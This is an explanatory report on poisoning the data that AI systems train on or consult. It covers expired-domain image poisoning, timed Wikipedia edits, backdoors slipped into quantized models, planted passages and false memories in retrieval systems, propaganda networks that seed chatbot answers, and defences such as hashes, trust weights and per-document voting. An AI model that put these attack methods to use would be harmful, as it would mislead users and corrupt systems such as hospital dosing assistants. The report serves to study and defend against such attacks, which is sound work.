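The simplest record is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from the whole file. The usual function, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. Changing one label from "unsafe" to "safe" gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The university publishes the hash next to the file, and the vendor recomputes it from its own copy. If the two hashes match, the vendor's file is identical to the one the university hashed. But an attacker who controls the university's web page can replace both the file and the hash.

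A digital signature prevents that. The university creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It signs the file's hash with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since signing and that someone holding the private key signed it. A thief with a copy of the private key can also produce valid signatures. The vendor also needs to know that the public key belongs to the university, and usually relies on a certificate from an organization that has checked.

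An append-only log protects the history of the file. In a simple version, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

If the university logs version 1 in March and a correction in June, rewriting the March entry would also change the June hash, so anyone who saved that hash can detect the change. A matching hash shows that the history has not changed since that person saved it, though an entry may have been false from the start. Sigstore, a widely used system for signing software, confirms the signer's identity through a login service and records identities and signatures in a log that verifiers consult (*Sentry*, 2025).

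The university adds content credentials by writing a statement of who compiled the prescriptions, which tools they used and what they edited, then signing it together with the file's hash. A valid credential proves that the signer attached this statement to this file.

If a contractor had marked 30 full kidney doses as safe before the university signed anything, the hash would still match, the signature would be valid, the log would be intact and the credentials would name the right department. All four checks compare the file with something recorded earlier, so they can't show that the labels are true, that training on them is harmless or that the description is honest.

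### Web addresses that change owners

A hash is useful only if someone computes it while the data are still sound. For reasons of cost, privacy or copyright, publishers of many large image-and-text datasets release a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images themselves. Each developer who uses such a dataset to train a model that can read pictures downloads the images later, sometimes years later.

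Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how a list of image addresses and captions can stop matching its description. Some of the addresses are on expired domains. Whoever buys one of these domains can put a different image at the old address, and later downloaders will pair it with the original caption. In 2023, US$60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. Another dataset, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collection had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired by then.

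The researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets and returned an error message instead of images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

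The remedy is to publish a hash of each image along with its address. The download program discards any image that does not match its hash, so a new owner of the domain can remove images from the dataset but not replace them. But the program also discards images that a website has merely resized or saved in another format. Carlini and colleagues measured this effect on Conceptual Captions, a list of 3.3 million images for which they had the 2018 originals. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so the check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62%. Almost all of these rejections would probably have been false alarms, since the search for attacks on this dataset had found only a domain reseller showing advertisements.

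A perceptual hash, which changes little when an image changes slightly, would keep more of the data. But an attacker can design a harmful image to match the hash.

### Edits timed before a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site. A false edit captured in a snapshot stays there even after volunteers correct the live page. The software that makes the snapshots copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a particular article. From 18 months of editing records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. Across other languages, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

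NSA cites 6.5% as the share of Wikipedia that attackers could poison. The researchers who estimated this figure thought it unlikely that anyone could reach it, because an attacker would have to edit every article without being banned or hitting Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing. For a single article, though, 6.5% may be too low, because they made cautious assumptions about timing and allowed only one attempt.

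One remedy is to copy the articles in random order. Bad edits lasted 2.5 hours on average, so if Wikipedia spread the copying randomly over 24 hours, the copy would include a given bad edit about 2.5/24, or 10%, of the time. Comparing this with the 6.5% figure does not show how much random ordering would help, because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate and the 10% is an average.

Alternatively, Wikipedia could delay each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. If the wait were a day instead of five minutes, editors would undo 90% of bad edits instead of 50%. Delay does not help if no editor notices the error, which is more likely in rarely read articles and in languages with few editors.

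### Why these remedies fail on the open web

An ordinary web page has no trusted first version to hash. It can change completely between visits for legitimate reasons, and no team of editors reviews the whole web. A developer can still use a hash to confirm that a downloaded crawl file is the one the archive released, but the file will include anything an attacker planted before the crawl.

NSA suggests a consensus rule, such as trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. Graf and colleagues' simulated comments are a reason to doubt this rule, since posting the same claim on thousands of sites is easy to automate. NSA also advises organizations that cannot check crawled data themselves to wait for better trust infrastructure before using such data.

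Dataset publishers have only partly adopted the hash remedy. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets (two versions of Conceptual Captions and four LAION lists) added SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes. Publishing hashes also helps only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, yet among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

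The researchers also notified Wikipedia, but they do not report that it changed its procedure. In May 2025, the NSA still described the snapshots as taken at known times.

### How accurate are dataset descriptions?

Licences are a convenient test of dataset descriptions because an auditor can compare the licence shown on a hosting site with the one the creator chose. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets back to their creators. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the licences were unspecified. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, 66% of the licences analysed were in a different category of permitted use from the creator's own, often a more permissive one. The researchers reduced the unspecified share to 30% by searching papers and code pages, so in many cases the information existed but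 had not stayed with the data.

Licence terms also disappear later, when software projects use models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a project used a model, the project adopted a more permissive licence that dropped restrictive clauses.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up audit, examined only works with permissive labels such as "MIT". Such licences allow almost any use but require people to pass on the licence text and copyright notice. Of 1,015 datasets, 96.5% lacked the text, and only 2.3% had both the text and the notice. Leaving these out is a milder fault than giving a false licence, since the creator may well have meant the label. Where a dataset did have a notice, only 28% of models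 kept it, but this figure is uncertain because so few datasets had one.

Their data also show how rarely anyone can trace a model to its training data. Of the 152,246 models they considered, they could link only 39,942 (26%) to a named dataset, even when they counted datasets listed for the models from which these were derived.

A missing record of origin can matter more than a missing licence. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues examined two health datasets shared on the website Kaggle, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Both failed a checklist on who collected the data, when, where and why, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. ThePrint reports that 125 peer-reviewed studies had used the datasets. Journals had retracted seven articles by July 2026, according to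 the researchers' university, QUT (2026).

The stroke dataset was still online later that month. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026), which is about a different dataset, describes a new preprint that defended using this one because more than 100 articles already had. The preprint took that number from the research criticizing the dataset. A signature would not have helped, because the uploader could have signed a file of unknown origin as easily as a genuine one.

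### A valid credential on an invented picture

In August 2025, Nikon added content credentials to its Z6III camera, using C2PA, an industry standard. The camera signs each photograph as it takes it. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode and used it to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signature correctly showed that a key in a Nikon camera had signed the file, but the camera had never photographed the scene.

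Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, so they continued to accept the picture. When Horshack turned that check on, the picture failed. Revocation also harmed honest users by invalidating the credentials on their genuine photographs.

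Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* also tests whether the camera captured a real three-dimensional subject or a flat image on a screen, because a signature alone cannot distinguish the two. The system still relies on the camera's software to sign only what the sensor recorded, which Nikon's software failed to do.

The equivalent failure for a dataset would be a labelling program that signs whatever a contractor uploads as "reviewed by a pharmacist". The vendor would need evidence that a pharmacist reviewed the data, such as a record of each correction signed by the pharmacist.

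### Signing standards and the files people run

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, now has a common format for signing models (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). NVIDIA uses it to sign every model in its own catalogue. OpenSSF and Kaggle built a prototype that signs models automatically when people upload them.

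The adoption of signing probably depends heavily on automation. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on 33% of 869,437 changes to software code. The share was 9.65% once changes made by bots and through GitHub's website, which signs automatically, were excluded. No one appears to have published a comparable count for training datasets.

The hospital may not be running the model that the developer signed. Many people who run models on their own machines use a quantized copy, in which a third party has stored the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the developer's signature covers the original weights but not this copy. If the third party signs the copy, the signature identifies that party but does not show that the copy was made faithfully, because someone who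 inserted a backdoor during the conversion could also sign the result validly.

Checking a third party's quantized version of a model means repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, which requires a record of how the conversion was done. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough to repeat it. The usual file format has no field for the software environment, and small differences in how computers round numbers can change the resulting file.

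Researchers could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files in four collections using only the published information, although these collections disclosed more than most. After supplying two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five on another. The problem therefore seems to be largely poor record-keeping. An exact match would still show only that the original weights were converted faithfully, because a backdoor in those weights would also be in the copy.

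The same problem arises whenever someone filters, translates or relabels a signed dataset. The original signature no longer matches, so the vendor needs either a new signature from a trusted party or enough detail to repeat the work.

### The ten practices in the joint information sheet

The NSA and its partner agencies recommend ten general practices. The table separates those with measured or mathematical support from those based on ordinary security experience.

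| Practice | Main advice | Support as a defence against bad data |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources and provenance | Use authoritative sources and log every change in a signed, append-only database | Partly measured: audits show how often records are missing, but not how much a log helps |
| Integrity in storage and transit | Compare hashes | Measured by Carlini and colleagues, including the cost in rejected images |
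| Signed revisions | Whoever changes the data signs the new version | Mathematical, for detecting later changes |
| Trusted infrastructure | Isolate processing and verify every access | General practice |
| Classification and access control | Match protection to sensitivity | General practice |
| Encryption | Encrypt data at rest, in transit and in use | General practice, mainly for secrecy |
| Secure storage | Use certified devices | General practice |
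| Privacy-preserving methods | Mask personal details, add statistical noise or train without pooling data | Partly mathematical, but for privacy rather than accuracy |
| Secure deletion | Erase drives before reuse | General practice, for secrecy |
| Regular risk assessment | Follow standard frameworks | General practice |

General practices can still be worth following. Encryption, for instance, is backed by decades of experience, although it doesn't protect against false labels entered by authorized people. The sheet's figures on the cost and reach of poisoning come from Carlini and colleagues, and the sheet includes no measurements of how much any of the ten practices reduces poisoning.

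Some of its more specific advice is easy to apply. The developer should check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop and audit the data if the check fails. Buyers should also ask suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. This would give the hospital only limited assurance, because a supplier who had never looked for poisoning could truthfully sign that it knew of none.

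The sheet also suggests that a sudden change in a system's performance is more likely to come from an attacker, and a slow one from data drift, which happens as current conditions gradually diverge from a model's training data. That rule would miss backdoors and false medical articles like those in Alber and colleagues' experiment, because neither necessarily lowers a model's ordinary test scores.

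### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act turns some of these recommendations into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 10 requires providers to manage the origin, collection, labelling and cleaning of their training, validation and test data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Article 15 requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Neither article prescribes hashes or signatures, and a signature alone would not satisfy the requirement on errors.

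Many of these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to a timetable from FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation. The later date would probably apply to the hospital's assistant if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

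The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). This could help a vendor check whether its dosing labels are less accurate for some groups of patients, since the check requires knowing which patients belong to each group.

Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had duties that include publishing a summary of their training content. The hospital could learn from such a summary what kinds of sources its vendor's underlying model used, but not whether any particular file was authentic or correctly labelled.

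## What happens when the documents or memories a model consults are false?

A hospital can remove a false drug guideline from its document store without retraining the model that consults it. But until someone notices that the guideline is false, it can affect every answer about that drug. Someone can also plant such a guideline without having access to the model.

### Retrieval and belief

A false passage changes an answer only if the search retrieves it and the model then bases its answer on it. The search passes a limited number of passages to the model, so the false one must match the question better than most genuine passages. It must then influence the answer more than the other retrieved passages and whatever the model learned in training. If the search retrieves a false passage for 90% of the questions it targets, and the model bases its answer on it in half of those cases, the passage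 changes 45% of the answers.

PoisonedRAG, an attack that Wei Zou and colleagues published in 2024, planted five false texts for each question it targeted. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded roughly 90% of the time.

The attack still works on small open models. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports results for one version of it against three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using ordinary search. The models gave the attacker's answer 73–86% of the time on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, and 47–48% of the time on MS-MARCO, a set of real web-search questions. Retrieval probably explains much of the difference, since the F1 score for finding the planted passages was 0.999 on HotpotQA and 0.708 on MS-MARCO. One of the models, Llama 3, answered only 18% of the MS-MARCO questions correctly under attack,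 so about a third of its answers were neither correct nor the attacker's. An attack success rate doesn't count these answers.

In many real systems, a second model, the reranker, reads each passage the search returns alongside the question and reorders the list. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that older attacks were far less effective against systems that split documents into passages and rerank them, though an attack designed for such systems was more effective.

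Combining keyword search with embeddings can also help. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested an attack that works only if the search returns two planted documents together. The search returned both in 38% of attempts when it used embeddings alone, and in none when it also used keywords. But plainly worded falsehoods that repeat the question's words would probably rank high in a keyword search too.

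Models also differ in how readily they rely on the text they consult. In the same study, seven of 15 attack scenarios succeeded against GPT-5.3, nine against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 against Llama 4. With only 15 scenarios, the true attack success rate against GPT-5.3 could be from about 21% to 73%, at 95% confidence.

### False memories in plain words

A false statement saved to memory can resurface in every later session on the same subject. Karunanidhi measured the damage in Aegis, an open-source memory system developed by the author's company, Quantify Labs.

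The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is somewhere in about 50 earlier conversations between a user and an assistant. Aegis stored each exchange as a separate memory, roughly 250 per question. It then retrieved the 15 memories that best matched the question and passed them to Claude Sonnet 5, which had to answer from them or say that they did not contain the answer.

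For each of 120 questions from the benchmark's 500, another model wrote three short exchanges that gave the same wrong answer. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the false memories gave the number as 15. The 360 false memories contained no commands, and nobody adjusted their wording to suit the search software. They made up 1.2% of the memory store and cut accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300.

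The search ranked a false memory first for every question. False memories took 20% of the places in the results, so the search returned all three each time. It usually returned the true memory too. In a variant with almost the same accuracy, 0.317, it returned the true evidence for 99% of questions. The model therefore failed mostly at the second step, choosing between one true account and three false ones.

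Aegis screens every memory before storing it. It checks the format, looks for passwords and other secrets, applies rules to detect typical injected commands, and uses a language model to classify suspicious text. The screen refused none of the 360 false memories, though it caught 83% of 250 prompt injections in a separate test.

Karunanidhi argues that a better screen would not have helped if it checked only the text. The text alone doesn't show whether the user has 15 playlists or 20, so the screen would already need the correct number. A hospital does have records to compare with, so software could check a patient's allergy record before the assistant saves a note that the patient tolerates penicillin.

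The 83% also needs qualification. Before the language model was added, the screen caught 62% of the injections, all through its search for secrets, because the injected text contained strings that looked like passwords. The paper's abstract pairs the 83% with a 1.5% false positive rate on harmless sentences containing suspicious words, but that rate is for the screen without the language model. The full screen wrongly flagged 3.5% of those sentences, while two other detectors flagged 42.8%.

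Karunanidhi calls this the weakest attack of its kind and describes the damage as a lower bound, because a real attacker could refine the wording. But the model that wrote the false memories was given the exact question and its true answer. An outsider could seldom predict that someone would ask about playlists. Questions are easier to predict in a hospital, because the assistant will check allergies and kidney function for almost every patient.

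### Why the trust weight failed at both settings

The screen let all the false memories in, so any protection had to come from the ranking. Aegis turns each memory's trust label into a number. The user's own conversations are "internal", with a trust value of 0.7, while web pages and the output of tools are "untrusted", with a value of 0. Leaving out smaller terms, such as one for age, the ranking score is

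score = (similarity weight × similarity to the question) + (trust weight × trust value).

An untrusted false memory outranks an internal true one if it is closer to the question by more than

margin = trust weight × trust gap / similarity weight.

The product shipped with a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60, so a false memory outranks a true one if it is more similar to the question by a margin of more than 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories were 0.32 more similar than the true ones because they repeated the question's wording. For example, if the true memory has a similarity of 0.50 and the false one 0.82, the true memory scores 0.300 + 0.105 = 0.405 and the false one scores 0.492. Accuracy with this setting was 0.317, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.300.

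Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45. This raised the margin to 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544, well above the attacker's 0.32. In the same example, the true memory now scores 0.470 and the false one 0.369. Accuracy rose to 0.475, although false memories still filled 8.8% of the places.

This margin is too wide, because it can also exclude untrusted memories that are accurate. An untrusted memory that matched the question perfectly, with a similarity of 1, would score 0.45, while an internal memory with a similarity of only 0.46 would score 0.207 + 0.245 = 0.452. A store of 250 memories on related subjects will usually contain 15 such internal memories, enough to fill every place.

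Karunanidhi predicted this problem from the formula and built two more stores to test it. In one, about 19% of the memories were harmless but labelled untrusted, so the label no longer applied only to false memories. The other had no planted memories, but the memories containing the true answers were labelled untrusted.

| Contents of the store | Trust weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine memories only | not applicable | 0.850 |
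| False memories added | off | 0.300 |
| False memories added | 0.15 | 0.317 |
| False memories added | 0.35 | 0.475 |
| False memories and harmless untrusted ones | off | 0.317 |
| False memories and harmless untrusted ones | 0.35 | 0.700 |
| No false memories, true evidence untrusted | off | 0.858 |
| No false memories, true evidence untrusted | 0.35 | 0.042 |

The accuracy of 0.700 makes the defence look better than it is, because none of the harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, so excluding them also removed distractions. When the evidence itself was untrusted, the ranking excluded it for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 0.0417, or five correct answers. The failure was at least visible, since 96% of the answers in this run were statements that the information was missing.

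A hospital could easily run into the second problem. If a letter from another hospital is the only record of a patient's reaction to penicillin, and outside letters count as untrusted, the assistant may never see the letter. Karunanidhi estimates that a system in which 10% of the evidence is untrusted would be unable to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

Karunanidhi instead proposes a quota, not yet tested, that would reserve some places for untrusted memories and cap how many they can take. The cap would probably have to be tight, because a limit of three places in 15 would have admitted every false memory in this experiment. A reserved place would help the penicillin letter only if no false memory were competing for it, because the choice between two untrusted memories depends on similarity, where the attacker's had an advantage of 0.32.

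The author had a commercial interest in Aegis doing well, so the unfavourable results are more credible than a favourable one would have been. However, they come from one memory system, one search method and one answering model. The arithmetic applies to any ranking that adds trust to similarity, but the amount of honest text a given trust weight excludes depends on how similar the stored memories are to each other. The experiment also assumes that every trust label is correct and that attackers cannot change the labels.

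### False stories on the open web

An assistant with web search reads pages that anyone can publish. The best-known attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, about 150 Moscow-based websites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week, according to Lawfare. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread. Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time and that seven cited the network's articles as sources.

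NewsGuard has also repeated a broader test of false claims in the news. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that chatbots gave false answers to 18% of questions in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as they gained access to live web search. In 2024, 26% of the answers they gave were therefore false (18 out of 69). If the questions they used to decline were no harder than the rest, answering every question accounts for about half of the increase.

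Error rates for individual chatbots differ widely from the averages. The Decoder lists rates for August 2025 that run from 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini to 40% for ChatGPT and 57% for Inflection's model. These are all rounded multiples of one thirtieth, which fits a test of 30 questions per chatbot. With so few questions, a rate of 40% has a standard error of about 9 points.

A test in July 2026 had better results. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026). Half of the questions were worded as if the story were true. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time.

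NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. Chatbots left a false story wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above the search results did worse than either. Google and DuckDuckGo objected to the method, and Google called the questions rare and unrepresentative. NPR's figures are not directly comparable with the 35% from 2025 because NPR also counted muddled answers as failures.

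Some researchers doubt that propaganda networks are mainly responsible for these failures. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. On this view, a chatbot cites a Pravda site mainly because nobody else has written about the claim. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, report results consistent with this. They tested 11 AI tools on ten pro-China falsehoods, and the tools repeated them 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin, where state media supply more of the available coverage.

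But filling the gap doesn't always solve the problem. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims before and after publishing articles about them, and got misinformation both times. Wack and other researchers found that fact checks may help a great deal once they enter a model's training data, though that takes longer than a web search. NPR also found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Either explanation could account for that, because when a story has few reliable sources, most of the sources available to cite are unreliable.

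An attacker can also choose a subject that nobody covers. Thomas Germain, the BBC reporter behind the invented hot-dog ranking, did this, and no other page contradicted him. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* lists ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews among the products he fooled. A false claim about a rare drug interaction might not have to compete with thousands of accurate pages, as one about a common drug would.

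*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, so a failure to debunk doesn't always mean that a model treated a false claim as true.

### Paying for a place in the answer

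Companies also pay to influence AI answers, a practice called generative engine optimization. The aim is to get a model to use the client's text in its answer, whereas older search optimization tried to get people to click on a link. In *数据攻防战里的矛与盾*, a China Youth Daily report (Zhang and Wang, 2026), the policy researcher Gao Yandong describes how a drug company might do this. The company rewrites its marketing in a structured, authoritative form, and an AI system then recommends the company's product when someone asks which medicine treats an illness. As with the disguised sales leaflet, every sentence could be true, but nothing marks the answer as advertising. Gao considers this a breach of China's rule that advertisements must be recognizable. In the same report, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan instead treats ordinary promotion as lawful and the use of technical means to generate false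 content as subject to regulation.

Governments use the same method. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank that published a hundred reports, totalling more than half a million words, in nine days. An advertising firm built it to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts.

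A model may cite a page without repeating its message. Many companies publish lists of the best products in their field and put themselves first. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that 83% of the AI answers that used such lists left out the company that published them. Google's AI summaries also cited these lists 38% less often than before.

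Google now includes attempts to manipulate its AI answers in its definition of spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May 2026 and notes that it applies existing rules rather than adding new ones. Enforcement is difficult because the planted text can be very short. True Logic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge* (2026) summarizes Cornell Tech research in which 13 planted words got a recommendation into 38–51% of sessions with AI research agents. The researchers found no reliable defence that preserved the quality of the results.

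### Answering from each document separately

When a model reads ten documents at once, one false document can influence how it interprets the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a method to prevent this. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into small groups, has the model answer from each group separately and combines the answers. A false passage can affect only its own group's answer, much as splitting training data among several models confines a planted example to one of them.

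One version of RobustRAG combines free-text answers by extracting their keywords, counting each keyword at most once per answer, and keeping those that appear often enough. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version combines the groups' predicted probabilities at every token. Because each probability is between 0 and 1, each group can add only a limited amount to the total.

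Suppose the hospital's assistant retrieves ten documents about a drug, two of them false, answers from each one separately, and takes a majority vote. Kidney patients should get half the usual dose, but both false documents recommend the full dose for them. If five of the eight genuine documents mention kidney patients, the half dose wins by five votes to two, and the other three documents give no answer. If only two mention them, the vote is tied. If only one does, the full dose wins by two votes to one, even though eight of the ten documents are genuine.

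Planted documents also push genuine ones out of the top ten. If two planted documents displace two that gave the right dose, a search that would have found five documents with the right dose finds three, and the right answer still wins by three to two. If the search would have found only four, the vote could tie at two to two. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that even a person could not answer reliably from the passages alone if there were at least as many false passages as useful ones.

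The RobustRAG experiments used three models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, and focused on cases where one passage in ten was planted. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of questions, the answer was provably guaranteed to stay correct whatever the planted passage contained. Another 33% were correct without an attack but had no guarantee under one. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG and injected commands from more than 90% to about 10%.

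Answering from each document separately can fail when the necessary information is spread over several documents. If one letter contains the patient's kidney function and another document contains the dosing table, neither alone is enough to work out the dose. Larger groups make it more likely that the two will be read together, but they also let false documents spoil a larger share of the votes. With five groups of two documents, two false documents can spoil two answers out of five instead of two out of ten. The method also takes more computing, since ten separate answers and a final one require 11 runs of the model instead of one, though each run processes less text.

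Defences can also cause errors. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compares answers to the same questions with and without planted passages, and with and without a defence. The defences stopped some attacks, but they also introduced the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared without them. Their ranking changed depending on how answers were judged. A hospital comparing products would need to see how many correct answers each one preserves, as well as how many attacks it stops.

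Voting would probably have done little to protect Karunanidhi's memory store. Each question had three false memories, which would have outvoted a true answer that appeared in only one or two genuine ones. The fake think tank's hundred reports would likewise get a hundred votes, though they all came from one source. Counting each website once would reduce them to one vote, but the Pravda network would still have about 150.

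## Does a model respect labels that state the source and authority of a text?

A system can use source labels before the model reads anything, for example to count each website once or to rank untrusted memories lower. A hospital could also give the model the label with the text, marking one passage as the pharmacy committee's and another as an unknown website's. Ideally, the label would affect how much the model relies on a claim, such as a maximum dose, and whether it carries out a command, such as a sentence in an email telling it to cancel an order. These are separate problems, because a text can contain a false claim without an injected command, or the reverse.

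### Source tags in training data

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training can teach a model to learn more from some sources than from others. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about the people under their aliases and on definitions linking an alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. One tag marked reliable definitions, which always agreed with the answers, and the other marked unreliable definitions, which never did. For example, if a reliable definition said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

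The researchers then fine-tuned the model on definitions of new aliases. All of these definitions were correct, whichever tag they carried, and this round contained no questions from which the model could learn which tag to rely on. The model still answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs.

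A source's past accuracy had therefore changed how much the model learned from its later statements. This would help a developer whose best guidelines all carried one tag, but also anyone who could put that tag on a falsehood. In another run, the tags matched the accuracy of the definitions only 95% of the time. The model relied more on false definitions with the good tag than on true ones with the bad tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones.

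Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the gradients for a definition and for its questions pointed in more similar directions when the definition carried the reliable tag, so a training step on the definition also improved the answers. They could not explain this alignment. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, a tag it had never seen led to better answers than the reliable tag, which doesn't fit the pattern. The experiments used artificial data, and the effect became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters.

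A web page's address is a natural label for its source. In 2025 Tianyu Gao and colleagues at Princeton University reported that putting each page's address before its text during pretraining let a model with 1.6 billion parameters match an ordinary one with a third less data. After this training, adding Wikipedia's address to a prompt made harmful output less common, and adding the address of an invented quiz site improved answers to general-knowledge questions. The address worked as a description of the kind of text to produce, even when the site didn't exist.

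A developer may also want to know which source an answer came from. In their standard set-up, Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not tell from their model's internal activity which tag a definition had carried. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to report the source itself. Each dataset has a tag, and the model is trained on every example both in its usual form and with a special token before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. The token works like a backdoor trigger, but one planted by the developer. When the developer adds it to a question, the model answers and then names a dataset.

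In tests with five datasets and two models of 8 billion parameters, the built-in tags named the correct dataset about 96% of the time on average. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters, which guessed the dataset from the finished answer, was right about 98% of the time. The built-in tags did better than outside methods when the model could answer only with a single letter, which left those methods almost no text to analyze, but the model could still see the question. The datasets covered very different subjects, so recognizing the subject would often be enough to identify the dataset. Datasets on the same subject, such as kidney cases from two suppliers, would be harder to tell apart.

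Mo and colleagues' model can also refuse to answer from a dataset the developer names. It refused nearly all questions from that dataset and almost none from the others. A vendor that discovered a poisoned dataset could use this until it retrains the model. But the tag identifies a whole dataset, so it would not separate 30 mislabelled kidney doses from the 9,970 other prescriptions in the same file.

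### Source names in the prompt

After training, a source label is just more text in the prompt, so the training experiments don't show how a model will treat it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put their definitions in the prompt instead of the training data, the effect of the tags did not appear.

In 2024, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein studied what influences a model's answers to disputed questions, using real web pages that argued for each side. The models relied mostly on how closely a page matched the question. Features that people tend to find convincing, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, made little difference. This suggests that the models of the time did not favour reliable sources or authoritative wording. Any forger can make a text relevant to a question, and the false memories in Karunanidhi's test were highly relevant.

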